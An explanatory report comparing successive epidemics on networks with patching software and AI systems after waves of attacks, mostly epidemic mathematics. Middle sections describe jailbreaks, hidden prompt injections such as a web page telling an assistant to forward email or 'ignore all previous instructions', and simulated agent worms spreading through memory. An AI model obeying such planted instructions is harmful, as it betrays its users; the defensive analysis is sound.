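# Does patching after each wave of attacks shrink or reshape what remains vulnerable? A comparison with successive epidemics on networks

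## What would it mean for a patch to act like immunity?

In epidemiology, people are immune to a disease if they cannot catch it, usually because they have already had it or because a vaccine protects them. Immunity limits the next outbreak by removing potential hosts and closing the routes of infection that ran through them. In computer security, a patch is a change to installed software that corrects a fault, and organisations often install one after attackers have begun to use the fault. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers treat computer viruses as epidemics, and as early as 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used an epidemic model to explain 50 months of reports from *Virus Bulletin*. Companies now also repair AI models after attacks. Whether these repairs leave less to attack, or only something different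 to attack, depends partly on what one counts.

### How an epidemic uses up its hosts

Most of the theory starts from the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost formulated in the 1920s but never published. It puts every member of a population into one of three states. Susceptible people do not have the disease but can catch it, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people can neither catch it nor pass it on. The recovered group includes the dead, because they have the same effect on spread as people who are immune. For this reason Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, prefers the word "removed".

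Write s, i and r for the fractions of the population in each state, β for the rate at which an infected person has contact with others, and γ for the rate at which infected people recover. The model is then

ds/dt = −βsi, di/dt = βsi − γi, dr/dt = γi.

The middle equation shows how an epidemic ends. Infections increase only while βs is larger than γ, and every new infection makes s smaller. Eventually too few susceptible people remain to keep βs above γ, and the number of cases falls even though the disease itself has not changed.

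All of this depends on recovery being permanent. In a related model, susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS), people who recover can catch the disease again straight away. A computer that someone has cleaned but not patched fits the SIS model, and *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, treats cleaned-up agents the same way.

The equations also assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In 2002 Newman replaced that assumption with a network. Each person is a node, and an edge joins two people who might infect each other because they live together, work together or sit side by side on the bus. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. The transmissibility, T, is the probability that an infected node passes the disease along a given edge before it recovers. If infectious contact between two people happens at rate r, and the infected person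 stays infectious for a time τ, then T = 1 − e^(−rτ). If such contact happens once every ten days on average and the person stays infectious for five days, T is about 0.39.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. With an R₀ of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, stress that R₀ depends on the population as well as on the germ; for measles it ranges from 12 to 18. Once some people are immune, the effective reproduction number is the more useful measure. It is the average number of new infections per case at a given moment, and the epidemic shrinks when it is below 1.

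If that happens because enough people are immune, the population has reached herd immunity. In simple models, the fraction who must be immune is 1 − 1/R₀. If each case would otherwise infect five people (R₀ = 5) but four of the five are immune, each case produces only one more. The threshold is then 80%, roughly the figure for smallpox. For measles it is about 95%. Herd immunity does not make every individual safe, as King and colleagues point out. A susceptible person is less likely to meet an infected one, but can still fall ill if they do.

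Topley and Wilson saw this kind of indirect protection in mice in 1923, in an experiment that *Global control of COVID-19* (2021) recounts. They exposed cages of mice to a bacterium, which killed 96.7% of the mice in cages where none were vaccinated and about 33.3% where all were. Simple averaging would predict a death rate of about 76% in cages where one third were vaccinated. The actual rate was 56.7%, so some of the benefit had gone to unvaccinated mice.

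It also matters which individuals become immune. In *Threshold effects for two pathogens spreading on a network* (2005), Newman took a network that a first epidemic had passed through and deleted every node it had infected, along with that node's edges. A second disease, or a second wave of the first, can spread only on what remains, called the residual network. Well-connected nodes are more likely to catch the first disease, so they are the most likely to be missing.

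### Exploits, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An exploit is a program or input that uses a fault in software to do something the owner does not permit. Attackers sometimes find a fault before anyone else knows of it, but according to *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), they are more likely to develop exploits once a vulnerability is public.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have different weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character with no rules. Others put the request in a code such as base64, which the model can read but its safety training may not have covered. A prompt injection is an instruction that an AI system follows after reading it in content where it was hidden. For example, a web page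 that an assistant is summarising might contain a sentence telling it to forward the user's email. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many such weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, which lets anyone who controls some of the data insert instructions.

Many writers call it "direct" prompt injection when the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions, and call the hidden kind "indirect". The survey *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and a prompt injection by how it works. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, tricking a translation tool into writing code breaks the application's rules but produces nothing a safety filter would flag.

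The difference affects what a fix can achieve. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that an agent that resists every jailbreak may still be open to direct prompt injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that the request in a jailbreak comes from a legitimate user. A check on who sent the instruction would therefore let a jailbreak through, though it might catch an instruction hidden in a web page.

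### What each repair changes

In a deployment network, each node is a running system and each edge is a channel through which content, code or credentials pass between systems. Defenders can do three rather different things to this network.

Patching a system hardens a node. Souppaya and Scarfone describe several other responses to a vulnerability, from buying insurance to accepting the risk, but only installing a patch, an update or a newer version completely eliminates the vulnerability without removing functionality. Shutting the system down also works, but it removes the node from the network. Patches are not always available. A vendor may need days, weeks or months to release one, and may never release one for software it no longer supports.

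Defenders can revoke access by withdrawing a password, key, permission or network route that one system uses to reach another. This removes an edge from the network but leaves the software at both ends as faulty as before.

A developer can also update a model, through further training or by adding filters around it. Biology has no close counterpart to this. Many applications run on a small number of underlying models, so, as NIST observes, a weakness in one model can affect many products. A repair can also reach them all at once. Twelve of the 15 academic trading systems examined in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) ran on models of the GPT-4 family. A developer that hosts its model can change it for every customer, but if it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded.

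| In an epidemic | In software and AI systems |
|---|---|
| A host (node) | A deployment: one running system |
| A contact (edge) | A channel for content, code or credentials |
| Infection | Compromise of a system |
| Transmissibility | The probability that a compromised system compromises its neighbour through a given channel |
| Immunity | A patch that hardens the system |
| Death | Shutting the system down |
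| Ending a contact | Revoking access |
| No close counterpart | A model update, which alters every system that runs the model |

Cleaning up after an attack is not in the right-hand column because it confers no immunity by itself. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the epidemic states to sessions of AI agents and counts a session as recovered if an operator has quarantined or reset it. This changes the session's context but not the model's weights, so if the text that caused the trouble turns up again, the same model will read it.

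### Ten systems in a star

In a simple example, ten systems have the same fault. One is a hub, say a shared file server, and the other nine, called leaves, exchange files only with the hub. The hub has degree 9 and each leaf has degree 1.

Suppose a network has one hub linked to nine leaves, with no other links, and there is time to patch only one system before the next attack. Nine systems will remain vulnerable whichever one is patched. Patching the hub removes every path between those nine, so an infection that gets into one can't spread to the others. If a leaf is patched instead, the hub still links the other eight leaves, and one infection can reach all nine vulnerable systems.

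If T is one half and the infection starts at a vulnerable system picked at random, it compromises an average of 3.7 systems before any patch, including the first. Patching a leaf lowers the average to about 3.4, and patching the hub lowers it to 1.

Suppose the administrator cuts all nine channels to the hub instead of patching anything. Ten systems are still vulnerable, more than after either patch, but an infection again cannot spread beyond the system where it starts. This outcome is the worst of the three only if we count vulnerable systems and ignore how they are connected.

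A repair shrinks the residual network if it leaves fewer vulnerable nodes, and reshapes it if it changes which nodes remain or how they connect, whatever their number. Patching a leaf mostly shrinks the network, cutting the channels only reshapes it, and patching the hub does both.

The star example has a single fault. Suppose instead that the ten systems are AI assistants running one model, and that five wordings of a prompt injection work on it. The developer trains the model to ignore two of them. No node is then vulnerable to those two wordings, but the network is unchanged for the other three. Which nodes count as vulnerable therefore depends on the attack, so describing what remains vulnerable requires a second quantity besides the residual network. This is the residual attack set, meaning the attacks that still succeed against a given system after someone has fixed it.

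The set of attacks that work on a system can also shrink or be reshaped. An update might remove two working attacks and make a new one possible. *JevBreak* (2026) records an upgrade that had both effects. Of 981 test cases, 107 attacks worked only on the old version and 57 only on the new one. The set of working attacks and the residual network can also change separately. Revoking access may break up the network without changing which attacks work on each system in it. A model update may reduce the number of working attacks but still leave every system vulnerable to at least one.

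### Which waves are epidemics?

In security reporting, a "wave" of attacks on AI systems can mean any of three different processes. In the simplest, people use a jailbreak directly on a model. They need only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send the model a prompt and read the reply. A thousand people may use the same jailbreak on the same day, but each incident starts with a person typing, and no session infects another. The prompt may pass from person to person on a forum, in which case the contagion is among the attackers. One prompt can also work on many systems without any contagion between them, because some jailbreaks found on openly published models work on closed ones too.

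Other attackers plant instructions where many AI systems will read them. This requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify a document or web page that a model will take in. The nearest medical analogy is a contaminated well, where many people fall ill from the same source. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Not all were hostile, since about 4,000 were there to protect a site's data and about 3,000 to detect bots. The most common instruction was to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

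Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these cases, so the wave looks easy to block. However, the researchers found candidates by matching a list of 3,963 known phrases, and this search would have missed an instruction in wholly new wording. The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure preserved.

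In both of these waves, patching one system does not protect its unpatched neighbours. In the star, an attacker who can send prompts directly to all nine vulnerable systems, or who plants a page that all nine will read, can attack all nine whichever machine the administrator patched. The channels between the systems make no difference; only the number of vulnerable systems and the number of attacks that still work matter.

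Channels start to matter when the attack copies itself from victim to victim. Programs that do this without human help are called worms. The Morris worm of 1988 used software faults and weak passwords to spread across the early internet within hours. Code Red later reached hundreds of thousands of machines in less than a day, and Slammer infected most of the machines vulnerable to it in about ten minutes. Of the three kinds of wave, only worms cause an epidemic among the victims, and only against them can a patch on one system protect another, as the vaccine protected the unvaccinated mice.

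AI agents can now carry such attacks, at least in simulation. An assistant reads a report containing a malicious instruction, stores the instruction in its memory and later writes it into a new document, which a colleague's assistant then reads. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), these attacks reached 60 to 80% of the agents, through chains of up to eight hand-overs. It is less clear what would make an agent immune. Older worms relied on faults that a vendor could correct, whereas an agent worm relies on the agent's readiness to follow instructions, which is also what makes the agent useful. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore concludes that no patch removes the vulnerability.

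## What does a first epidemic leave for a second?

People who escape an epidemic tend to have fewer contacts than average, and some of their contacts are now dead or immune. In 2005, Newman worked out under what conditions a second disease can still spread among those who escaped.

The calculation assumes that the first disease either kills the people it infects or leaves them completely immune to the second, and that it has ended before the second arrives. The calculation would also hold for a computer worm if every machine the worm infected ended up patched or switched off.

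### Tossing the coins in advance

Suppose that every infected node stays infectious for the same length of time. The disease then crosses each edge from an infected node to a susceptible neighbour with the same probability, T, independently of the other edges. In the SIR model nobody catches the disease twice, so each edge has at most one chance to transmit it. We therefore get the same distribution of outbreaks if we decide which edges will transmit before choosing the first case, by marking each edge independently with probability T. The outbreak then reaches exactly the nodes connected to the first case by a path of marked edges.

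Physicists call this procedure bond percolation and call a group of nodes joined by marked edges a cluster. When T is small, every cluster is small, and so is every outbreak. When T is above a critical value called the epidemic threshold, one cluster, the giant component, contains a substantial share of all the nodes, however large the network. An outbreak becomes an epidemic if it starts inside the giant component and otherwise dies out after a few cases.

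Newman's 2002 paper also claimed that the equivalence holds when some people stay infectious for longer than others, provided T is the average probability of transmission. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that this is not quite right. Someone with a long infectious period is likely to infect several contacts, so transmission along one of their edges is correlated with transmission along the others, whereas separate coin tosses are independent. In the paper's counterexample, everyone has two contacts, half of the people are never infectious, and the other half remain so almost indefinitely. The first case then infects nobody half of the time, but separate coin tosses would give a probability of a quarter. The coin tosses therefore give the wrong distribution of outbreak sizes and the wrong chance that an epidemic starts, but the right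 threshold and final size of an epidemic.

### Networks that are random except for their degrees

Let pₖ be the fraction of nodes with degree k. We build the network by giving each node as many loose ends as its degree, then joining all the loose ends in random pairs. Short loops are very rare in a large network of this kind, so the surroundings of a node look like a branching tree.

The node at the end of an edge is not a typical node. If half of the nodes have degree 1 and half have degree 3, then three quarters of the loose ends belong to nodes of degree 3, and an edge followed at random leads to one of them three times out of four. In general, the probability of arriving at a node of degree k is proportional to kpₖ. A disease that has arrived along one edge can only move on along the others, so what matters for its spread is the number of other edges, which Newman calls the excess degree.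 The probability that it equals k is

qₖ = (k + 1)pₖ₊₁ / z,

where z is the mean degree.

The derivation stores these two distributions in a pair of generating functions:

F₀(x) = Σ pₖxᵏ and F₁(x) = Σ qₖxᵏ = F₀′(x)/z.

Suppose each of a node's edges independently fails to infect it with probability x. A node with k edges then escapes infection with probability xᵏ. F₀(x) is the average of xᵏ over all nodes, so it is the fraction of the network that escapes. F₁(x) is the same average for a node reached by following an edge, counting only its other edges.

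The slope of F₁ at x = 1, written F₁′(1), is the mean excess degree. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so a new case has that many people to infect and infects a fraction T of them. The basic reproduction number is therefore R₀ = T F₁′(1), and the epidemic threshold, where R₀ = 1, is

T_c = 1/F₁′(1) = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩),

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean of the squared degrees. Newman's argument is a physicist's one. Janson, Luczak and Windridge (2013), in *Law of large numbers for the SIR epidemic on a random graph*, proved rigorously that there is such a threshold. Below it only a small number of infections occur, and above it a large outbreak has a real chance of happening even in an arbitrarily large network.

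### Who escapes the first epidemic

Let u be the probability that a given neighbour does not infect a node during the epidemic. This can come about in two ways. The edge may fail to transmit, which has probability 1 − T. Or the edge would have transmitted, but the neighbour never caught the disease. The neighbour avoids it only if none of its own other edges infects it, and the probability of that is F₁(u). Hence

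u = 1 − T + T F₁(u).

The unknown appears on both sides because one person's escape depends on their neighbours' escape, which depends on the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. In practice one guesses a value for u, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until the number settles. A node of degree k escapes with probability uᵏ, so the fraction of the population that the epidemic infects is

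S = 1 − F₀(u).

Placing edges between randomly chosen pairs of nodes produces a network whose degrees follow a Poisson distribution. If the mean degree is 3, F₀ and F₁ are both e^(3(x−1)), and the epidemic threshold is 1/3. A first disease with T = 0.4 then has an R₀ of 1.2. Solving the equation gives u ≈ 0.875 and S ≈ 0.31, so the epidemic infects about 31% of the population. If the infectious period is fixed, S is also the probability that a randomly chosen first case starts an epidemic, so about two in three introductions would not start one.

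The chance of escaping infection falls exponentially with a person's number of contacts. In this example, someone with one contact escapes 87% of the time, someone with three contacts 67% of the time, and someone with ten 26% of the time. The people who catch the disease have 3.8 contacts on average, compared with 2.6 for those who do not.

### The network that remains

The second disease can spread only if the residual network, made up of the nodes that escaped the first and the edges between them, is well enough connected.

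Consider a node of degree k that has escaped. Each of its edges leads either to another node that escaped or to an infected node that failed to transmit. The first possibility has probability F₁(u). The second has probability (1 − T)(1 − F₁(u)), which the equation for u reduces to u − F₁(u). The probability that a node of degree k escapes and has exactly m edges left is therefore

[k! / (m!(k − m)!)] · F₁(u)ᵐ · [u − F₁(u)]ᵏ⁻ᵐ.

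Averaging this over all degrees, and dividing by the fraction of nodes that escaped, F₀(u), gives the degree distribution of the residual network. Its generating function is

G₀(x) = F₀(u + (x − 1)F₁(u)) / F₀(u),

and the one for excess degree is

G₁(x) = F₁(u + (x − 1)F₁(u)) / F₁(u).

The residual network is again random apart from its degrees, so the rule for the first threshold applies to it as well. The slope of G₁ at x = 1 works out as F₁′(u), and the threshold for the second epidemic is

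T′ = 1/F₁′(u).

This is the formula for T_c with u in place of 1. Since F₁ gets steeper as x increases and u is at most 1, the second threshold is never lower than the first.

A transmissibility is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If F₁′(u) is less than 1, then T′ is greater than 1 and no second disease can cause an epidemic, however contagious it is. The borderline case is

F₁′(u) = 1,

and the value of T for the first disease that produces it is the coexistence threshold, T_x. Both diseases can cause epidemics only if the first has a transmissibility between T_c and T_x. Below T_c the first disease does not spread, and above T_x it leaves the survivors too scattered for the second.

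In the Poisson network with mean degree 3, F₁′(u) = 3F₁(u) = 3(1 − S), so the borderline comes when the first epidemic has infected exactly two thirds of the population. At that point F₁(u) = 1/3, which gives u = 1 − (ln 3)/3. Rearranging the equation for u gives T = (1 − u)/(1 − F₁(u)), and so

T_x = (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.549.

A first disease with T = 0.4 is well below this. It leaves a residual network with a mean degree of about 2.06, and a second epidemic needs a transmissibility above 0.486. The fall in mean degree from 3 to 2.06 has two causes. The people who escaped had only 2.62 contacts each to begin with, and they then lost about a fifth of those to the first epidemic. (Deleting 31% of the nodes at random would happen to leave the same mean degree in a Poisson network, though not in most others.)

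Even so, a sufficiently transmissible second epidemic could spread widely. Before the first epidemic, 94% of the nodes in this network belonged to one connected part. Afterwards, one connected part contains about 81% of the nodes that escaped infection, or 56% of the original population.

### Why the same disease cannot simply return

In the example, the second threshold of 0.486 is higher than the first disease's transmissibility of 0.4. Karrer and Newman (2011), in *Competing epidemics on complex networks*, proved that the second threshold, T′, is never less than the first disease's transmissibility, T, so a second epidemic must be more transmissible than the first. Ball, Lashari and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the spread of two successive SIR epidemics on a configuration model*, give the intuitive reason. The first epidemic ended because, by the end, each case was infecting fewer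 than one other person on average. If the same disease came back to the same survivors, this would be true from the start.

The second epidemic can also come from the same disease, because transmissibility depends on behaviour as well as on the germ. Ball and colleagues were thinking of the first half of 2020, when many countries brought COVID-19 down to low levels with heavy restrictions and then relaxed them. A virus that spread with a low T under restrictions can return with a higher T when people resume their usual contacts. It can cause a second epidemic only if the new T is above T′.

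*An exact N-strain epidemic model using bond percolation* (Mann, Smith and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to any number of successive epidemics. The threshold rises or stays the same with each one, and each disease has to be more transmissible than the last. This is easy to work out by hand for a Poisson network, because the residual network is also Poisson, with a lower mean degree. The table continues the example through three waves, with transmissibilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

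| Wave | Transmissibility | Threshold it had to exceed | Share of original population infected | Mean degree of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.333 | 31% | 2.06 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.486 | 24% | 1.33 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.753 | 5% | 1.18 |

A fourth disease would need a transmissibility above 0.85. The three waves together infect about 61% of the population, whereas the third disease alone would have infected about 88% if it had arrived first. After the first two waves, many of the people it could have infected are no longer linked to anyone ill by an unbroken chain of susceptible contacts. They are still vulnerable, but most of them are now in small groups that the disease can reach only if somebody brings it in from outside.

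### When the hubs have gone

The two epidemics differ most in networks where a few nodes have an enormous number of contacts. In a power-law network, the fraction pₖ of nodes with k contacts is proportional to k^(−α), so many nodes have few contacts and a few hubs have very many. Physicists often call these networks scale-free.

When α is between 2 and 3, the mean degree is finite but ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, because the hubs contribute so much to it. The formula for T_c then gives zero, so any disease, however weakly transmissible, can cause an epidemic. In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this result to explain a puzzle in the computer virus records, which the review by Wang and colleagues describes. Virus strains survived so long that their transmission rate seemed far above the epidemic threshold, yet they infected so few machines that it seemed barely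 above it. Their model was SIS, in which a machine can catch the virus again, but the threshold also vanishes in the SIR model.

The second disease does have a threshold, because a hub almost never escapes the first. If u is even slightly below 1, the escape probability uᵏ is tiny when k is in the thousands, so the residual network is no longer a power-law network. In the sum for F₁′(u), these powers of u shrink much faster than the contribution of the hubs grows, so the sum is finite and T′ = 1/F₁′(u) is above zero.

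For a power-law network with α = 2.5, solving F₁′(u) = 1 numerically gives a coexistence threshold of about 0.35. A first epidemic at that threshold infects only about 17% of the nodes, compared with two thirds in the Poisson network. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because only about 61% of the power-law network's nodes belonged to one connected part to begin with. Still, losing those particular 17% is enough to stop every later epidemic, and the first epidemic reaches them without anyone targeting them.

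Newman concluded from this that lowering transmissibility can never eradicate a single disease on such a network, because there is no threshold to get below. If two diseases compete for the same hosts, lowering transmissibility can eradicate one of them, but not both.

Real networks do not have hubs of unlimited size, so the missing threshold is an idealisation. In his 2002 paper Newman considered a power-law network with α = 2 in which nodes with many more than ten contacts are rare, and found a threshold of 0.329. Ball and colleagues exclude the pure power law from their model by requiring ⟨k²⟩ to be finite. But hubs are still lost when their size is limited. Mann and colleagues simulated successive epidemics on networks of 30,000 nodes where degrees much above 20 were rare. With each wave the degree distribution moved further from a power law and closer to an exponential one, in which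 very high degrees are far less common.

### Loops, and contacts that stay put

The derivation assumes that contacts between survivors don't change, so people don't replace friends who have died or avoid others because of the outbreak. It also assumes complete immunity, though many infections give only partial protection. Finally, it assumes that the network has few short loops, but in real social networks two friends of the same person are often friends with each other.

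Mann, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Two-pathogen model with competition on clustered networks*, studied the effect of such triangles. In a triangle, a disease that fails to pass directly from one person to another may still get there through their mutual friend. In Poisson networks with a mean degree of 2, adding triangles while holding the mean degree fixed lowered the first epidemic threshold from 0.5 to about 0.41. The coexistence threshold also fell, and for all but small amounts of clustering the gap between the two narrowed, so a second epidemic was possible after a smaller range of first epidemics.

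The effect reversed in a different set of networks, where equal numbers of nodes had degrees 2, 4 and 6. There, triangles generally raised the coexistence threshold compared with a random network of the same degrees, except in a network with its triangles concentrated among low-degree nodes, which behaved like the Poisson networks. Mann and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the tendency of nodes to connect to others of similar degree, rather than the triangles themselves. Adding triangles to a Poisson network increases that tendency. So we can't tell whether a second epidemic is more or less likely just from knowing that a network has many triangles.

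Wang and colleagues compared methods for predicting the SIR threshold on 56 real networks. A method that used the full map of who is connected to whom was more accurate than simpler ones, including those based only on degrees. Newman's formulas use only the degree distribution, so we shouldn't expect their exact values to hold for a particular real network. The argument that an epidemic removes well-connected nodes first depends much less on such details.

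### Two diseases at once

Karrer and Newman studied two diseases that start at the same moment, each from one randomly chosen person, where catching either gives immunity to both. In a large enough network, this case doesn't need an entirely new theory, because exponential growth soon puts one disease far ahead of the other.

Suppose the slower disease grows at 80% of the rate of the faster one. When the faster has infected a million people, the slower has infected about 63,000. The share of the network that the slower disease has reached when the faster one begins to run out of hosts shrinks toward zero as network size increases. In this limit, the faster disease spreads as though it were alone, and the slower one can spread only through the residual network. Newman's results for successive epidemics therefore apply, with the faster-growing disease treated as the first.

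The two diseases can therefore coexist only if the one that grows more slowly has the higher transmissibility. Otherwise it cannot spread on the part of the network that the other leaves. Since higher transmissibility speeds up growth, the slower disease must also take longer to pass from one person to the next. In a Poisson network, it must take at least twice as long. Karrer and Newman suspected that real diseases seldom meet this condition, since one would expect the more transmissible disease to grow faster.

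Suppose two diseases with transmissibilities of 0.45 and 1 spread on the same Poisson network with mean degree 3. If the first takes a quarter as long as the second to pass from person to person, it grows slightly faster and infects about 47% of the population, and the second then infects another 34%. If the first takes 0.4 times as long, with both transmissibilities unchanged, the second grows faster, infects 94% and leaves almost nothing for the first.

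Karrer and Newman also calculated how high the first disease's transmissibility can be before it shuts out one particular successor, rather than every possible successor. For a Poisson network with mean degree c and a successor of transmissibility T₂, the limit is

T₂ ln(cT₂) / (cT₂ − 1).

With c = 3 and T₂ = 1, this gives 0.549, as before. A successor with T₂ = 0.8 spreads less easily, so the limit falls to about 0.50. They also call this limit the coexistence threshold, but this report uses the term in its 2005 sense, for the point beyond which no successor can spread.

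The faster and slower diseases separate clearly only if the network is extremely large. In a finite population, a slower disease with a head start may infect many people before the faster one catches up. Suppose the slower disease grows at 90% of the faster one's rate and starts with ten cases, while the faster one starts with one. The faster disease is certain to overtake it only in a network of far more than 10 billion nodes, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even when both diseases start together, luck in the first few infections can produce such a lead. In simulations on networks of up to a million nodes, when the growth rates were close, the slower disease sometimes won and left too few hosts for the faster one to spread.

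## Does an epidemic protect more than immunising as many people at random?

Suppose an epidemic leaves 40% of a population immune, while a vaccination campaign in an identical population immunises a random 40%. The same number remain susceptible in both, but a new disease will usually spread further in one than in the other. Administrators face a similar choice when they can patch either the machines that a worm infected or the same number picked at random.

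Two effects work against each other. One is that an epidemic tends to reach people with many contacts, so it removes more edges from the network than random vaccination does. Ferrari and colleagues called this "network frailty" in 2006. Ueki, Thompson and Banaji (2026) describe in *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* how the people who escaped infection have fewer connections and longer paths between them, which makes it harder for the next outbreak to spread.

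The opposing effect is the localisation of immunity. Everyone infected after the first case catches the disease from a neighbour, so immune people end up next to one another. An immune person protects others by blocking routes between susceptible people, and someone surrounded by other immune people blocks very few. In *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks*, Hiraoka, Ghadiri and colleagues (2023) measured both effects and found that which is stronger depends on the network's structure.

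### When everyone has the same number of contacts

In a random network where everyone has exactly three contacts, there are no hubs for an epidemic to reach first, so localisation acts alone.

A new case has two contacts besides the person who infected them. If vaccination makes a random fraction φ of the population immune, an average of 2(1 − φ) of those contacts are susceptible. Once half the population is immune, this average is 1, and even a disease that always transmits cannot cause an epidemic.

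Under Newman's condition from the previous section, a second disease can spread after an epidemic only if F₁′(u) is above 1, where u is the probability that a given neighbour does not infect a node. In this network F₁(x) = x², so the threshold is 2u = 1, or u = 1/2. A person with three contacts then escapes infection with probability u³ = 1/8. The epidemic therefore has to infect seven eighths of the population to give the same protection as vaccinating half at random.

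At that borderline, only one person in eight is still susceptible, yet half of a susceptible person's contacts are susceptible too. The epidemic has left susceptible people in clusters, and a new disease that enters a cluster can infect more people than the overall level of immunity would suggest.

### A network with hubs

Now suppose that 90% of nodes have degree 2 and 10% are hubs with degree 12. The mean degree is 3 and the epidemic threshold is 0.2. Hubs have 40% of all the edge ends, so

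F₁(x) = 0.6x + 0.4x¹¹.

For a first disease with T = 0.4, solving Newman's equation gives u ≈ 0.81. A node of degree 2 escapes infection with probability u² ≈ 0.66 and a hub with probability u¹² ≈ 0.08. The epidemic infects about 40% of all nodes, including 92% of the hubs. Hubs fall from one in ten of all nodes to about one in 75 of those that remain. The threshold for a second disease, 1/F₁′(u), rises to about 0.88.

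Immunising 40% of nodes at random has a much smaller effect. It does not change the mix of degrees among the remaining nodes and cuts their susceptible contacts by 40%, so the threshold rises only to 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33.

To see how much localisation weakens the epidemic's protection, we can immunise the same number of nodes of each degree as the epidemic did, but pick them from all over the network. Hiraoka and colleagues call this proportional immunisation. A node of degree k remains with probability uᵏ, as before, but its fate no longer depends on its neighbours' fates. The average number of susceptible contacts to which a new case could pass a disease on is then

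Σ k(k − 1)pₖuᵏ / z = u²F₁′(u),

compared with F₁′(u) after a real epidemic. Here that is about 0.75 instead of 1.14, so no second disease could spread at all.

| Who is immune | Share of a susceptible node's contacts that are susceptible | Susceptible contacts to which a new case could pass the disease | Threshold for the next disease | Largest connected part, as a share of the original network |
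|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 5 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 40% at random | 60% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 39% |
| The 40% whom the epidemic infected | 65% | 1.14 | 0.88 | 7% |
| 40% with the same degrees as those infected, in scattered places | 43% | 0.75 | None can spread | Almost nothing |

The loss of the hubs clearly outweighs localisation in this network. If the next disease always transmits, it can reach 39% of the original population after random immunisation but only 7% after the epidemic. However, someone who considered only the degrees of the immune nodes would wrongly conclude that the population was completely safe.

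The contrast is greatest in the power-law networks of the previous section, where the epidemic threshold is zero. Random immunisation divides the threshold by the fraction of nodes still susceptible, so the threshold would stay at zero even if 90% of the nodes were immunised. An epidemic that infected about 17% of the nodes, however, was enough to prevent every later epidemic.

### Where the two effects cancel

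In the Poisson example of the previous section, the epidemic left the same mean degree as deleting 31% of the nodes at random, because two differences cancel exactly. The people who escaped had fewer contacts before the epidemic, but they lost a smaller share of them (about 21%, compared with 31% under random deletion) because immunity is localised.

Hiraoka and colleagues proved that this is no accident, and that among networks that are random except for their degrees, only Poisson networks produce such a tie for epidemics of every size. Part of the argument is short. After an epidemic, the probability that a randomly chosen edge joins two susceptible people is F₁(u)². After random immunisation of the same number, it is F₀(u)². If the two kinds of immunity are always to give equal protection, these have to match, so F₀(u) = F₁(u) for every u. But F₁ is the slope of F₀ divided by the mean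 degree z. The slope of F₀ must therefore always be z times its value, and the only function that satisfies this and equals 1 at x = 1 is

F₀(x) = e^(z(x−1)),

which is the generating function of the Poisson distribution. The proof then confirms that Poisson networks meet all the other conditions for a tie as well.

On a Poisson network, then, an epidemic shrinks what remains vulnerable but reshapes it no more than immunising as many people at random would. A second epidemic with a given transmissibility would also be the same size in either case.

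### Contacts between people who live near each other

The networks described so far do not include geography. Hiraoka and colleagues also simulated networks in which nodes have positions on a map and mostly connect to others nearby. Most of these simulations used 10,000 nodes with an average of six contacts each. After each epidemic they measured the largest connected group of susceptible nodes, which limits how far any later disease can spread from a single case. They compared it with the largest group left by random and by proportional immunisation of the same number of nodes.

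| Variation in number of contacts | Contacts at random | Contacts mostly nearby |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random immunisation protects more | Random immunisation protects more |
| Poisson | Tie | Random immunisation protects more |
| Wider than Poisson (negative binomial) | Epidemic protects more | Random immunisation can protect more |
| Power law | Epidemic protects more | Epidemic protects more |

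Geography strengthens localisation because an outbreak among neighbours fills a compact area. Only people along the area's boundary, which is short for its size, have both immune and susceptible contacts, and the network outside is almost untouched. To vary the strength of this effect in the simpler networks, the researchers swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links, which made connections longer without changing anyone's number of contacts. The more local the connections were, the less protection the epidemic gave relative to random immunisation.

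In the networks with hubs, an epidemic always protected less than proportional immunisation, even when it protected more than random immunisation. In regular random networks, the three kinds of immunity gave nearly the same result when each node had 12 or 24 contacts instead of six, because almost all the susceptible nodes stayed connected whichever nodes were removed.

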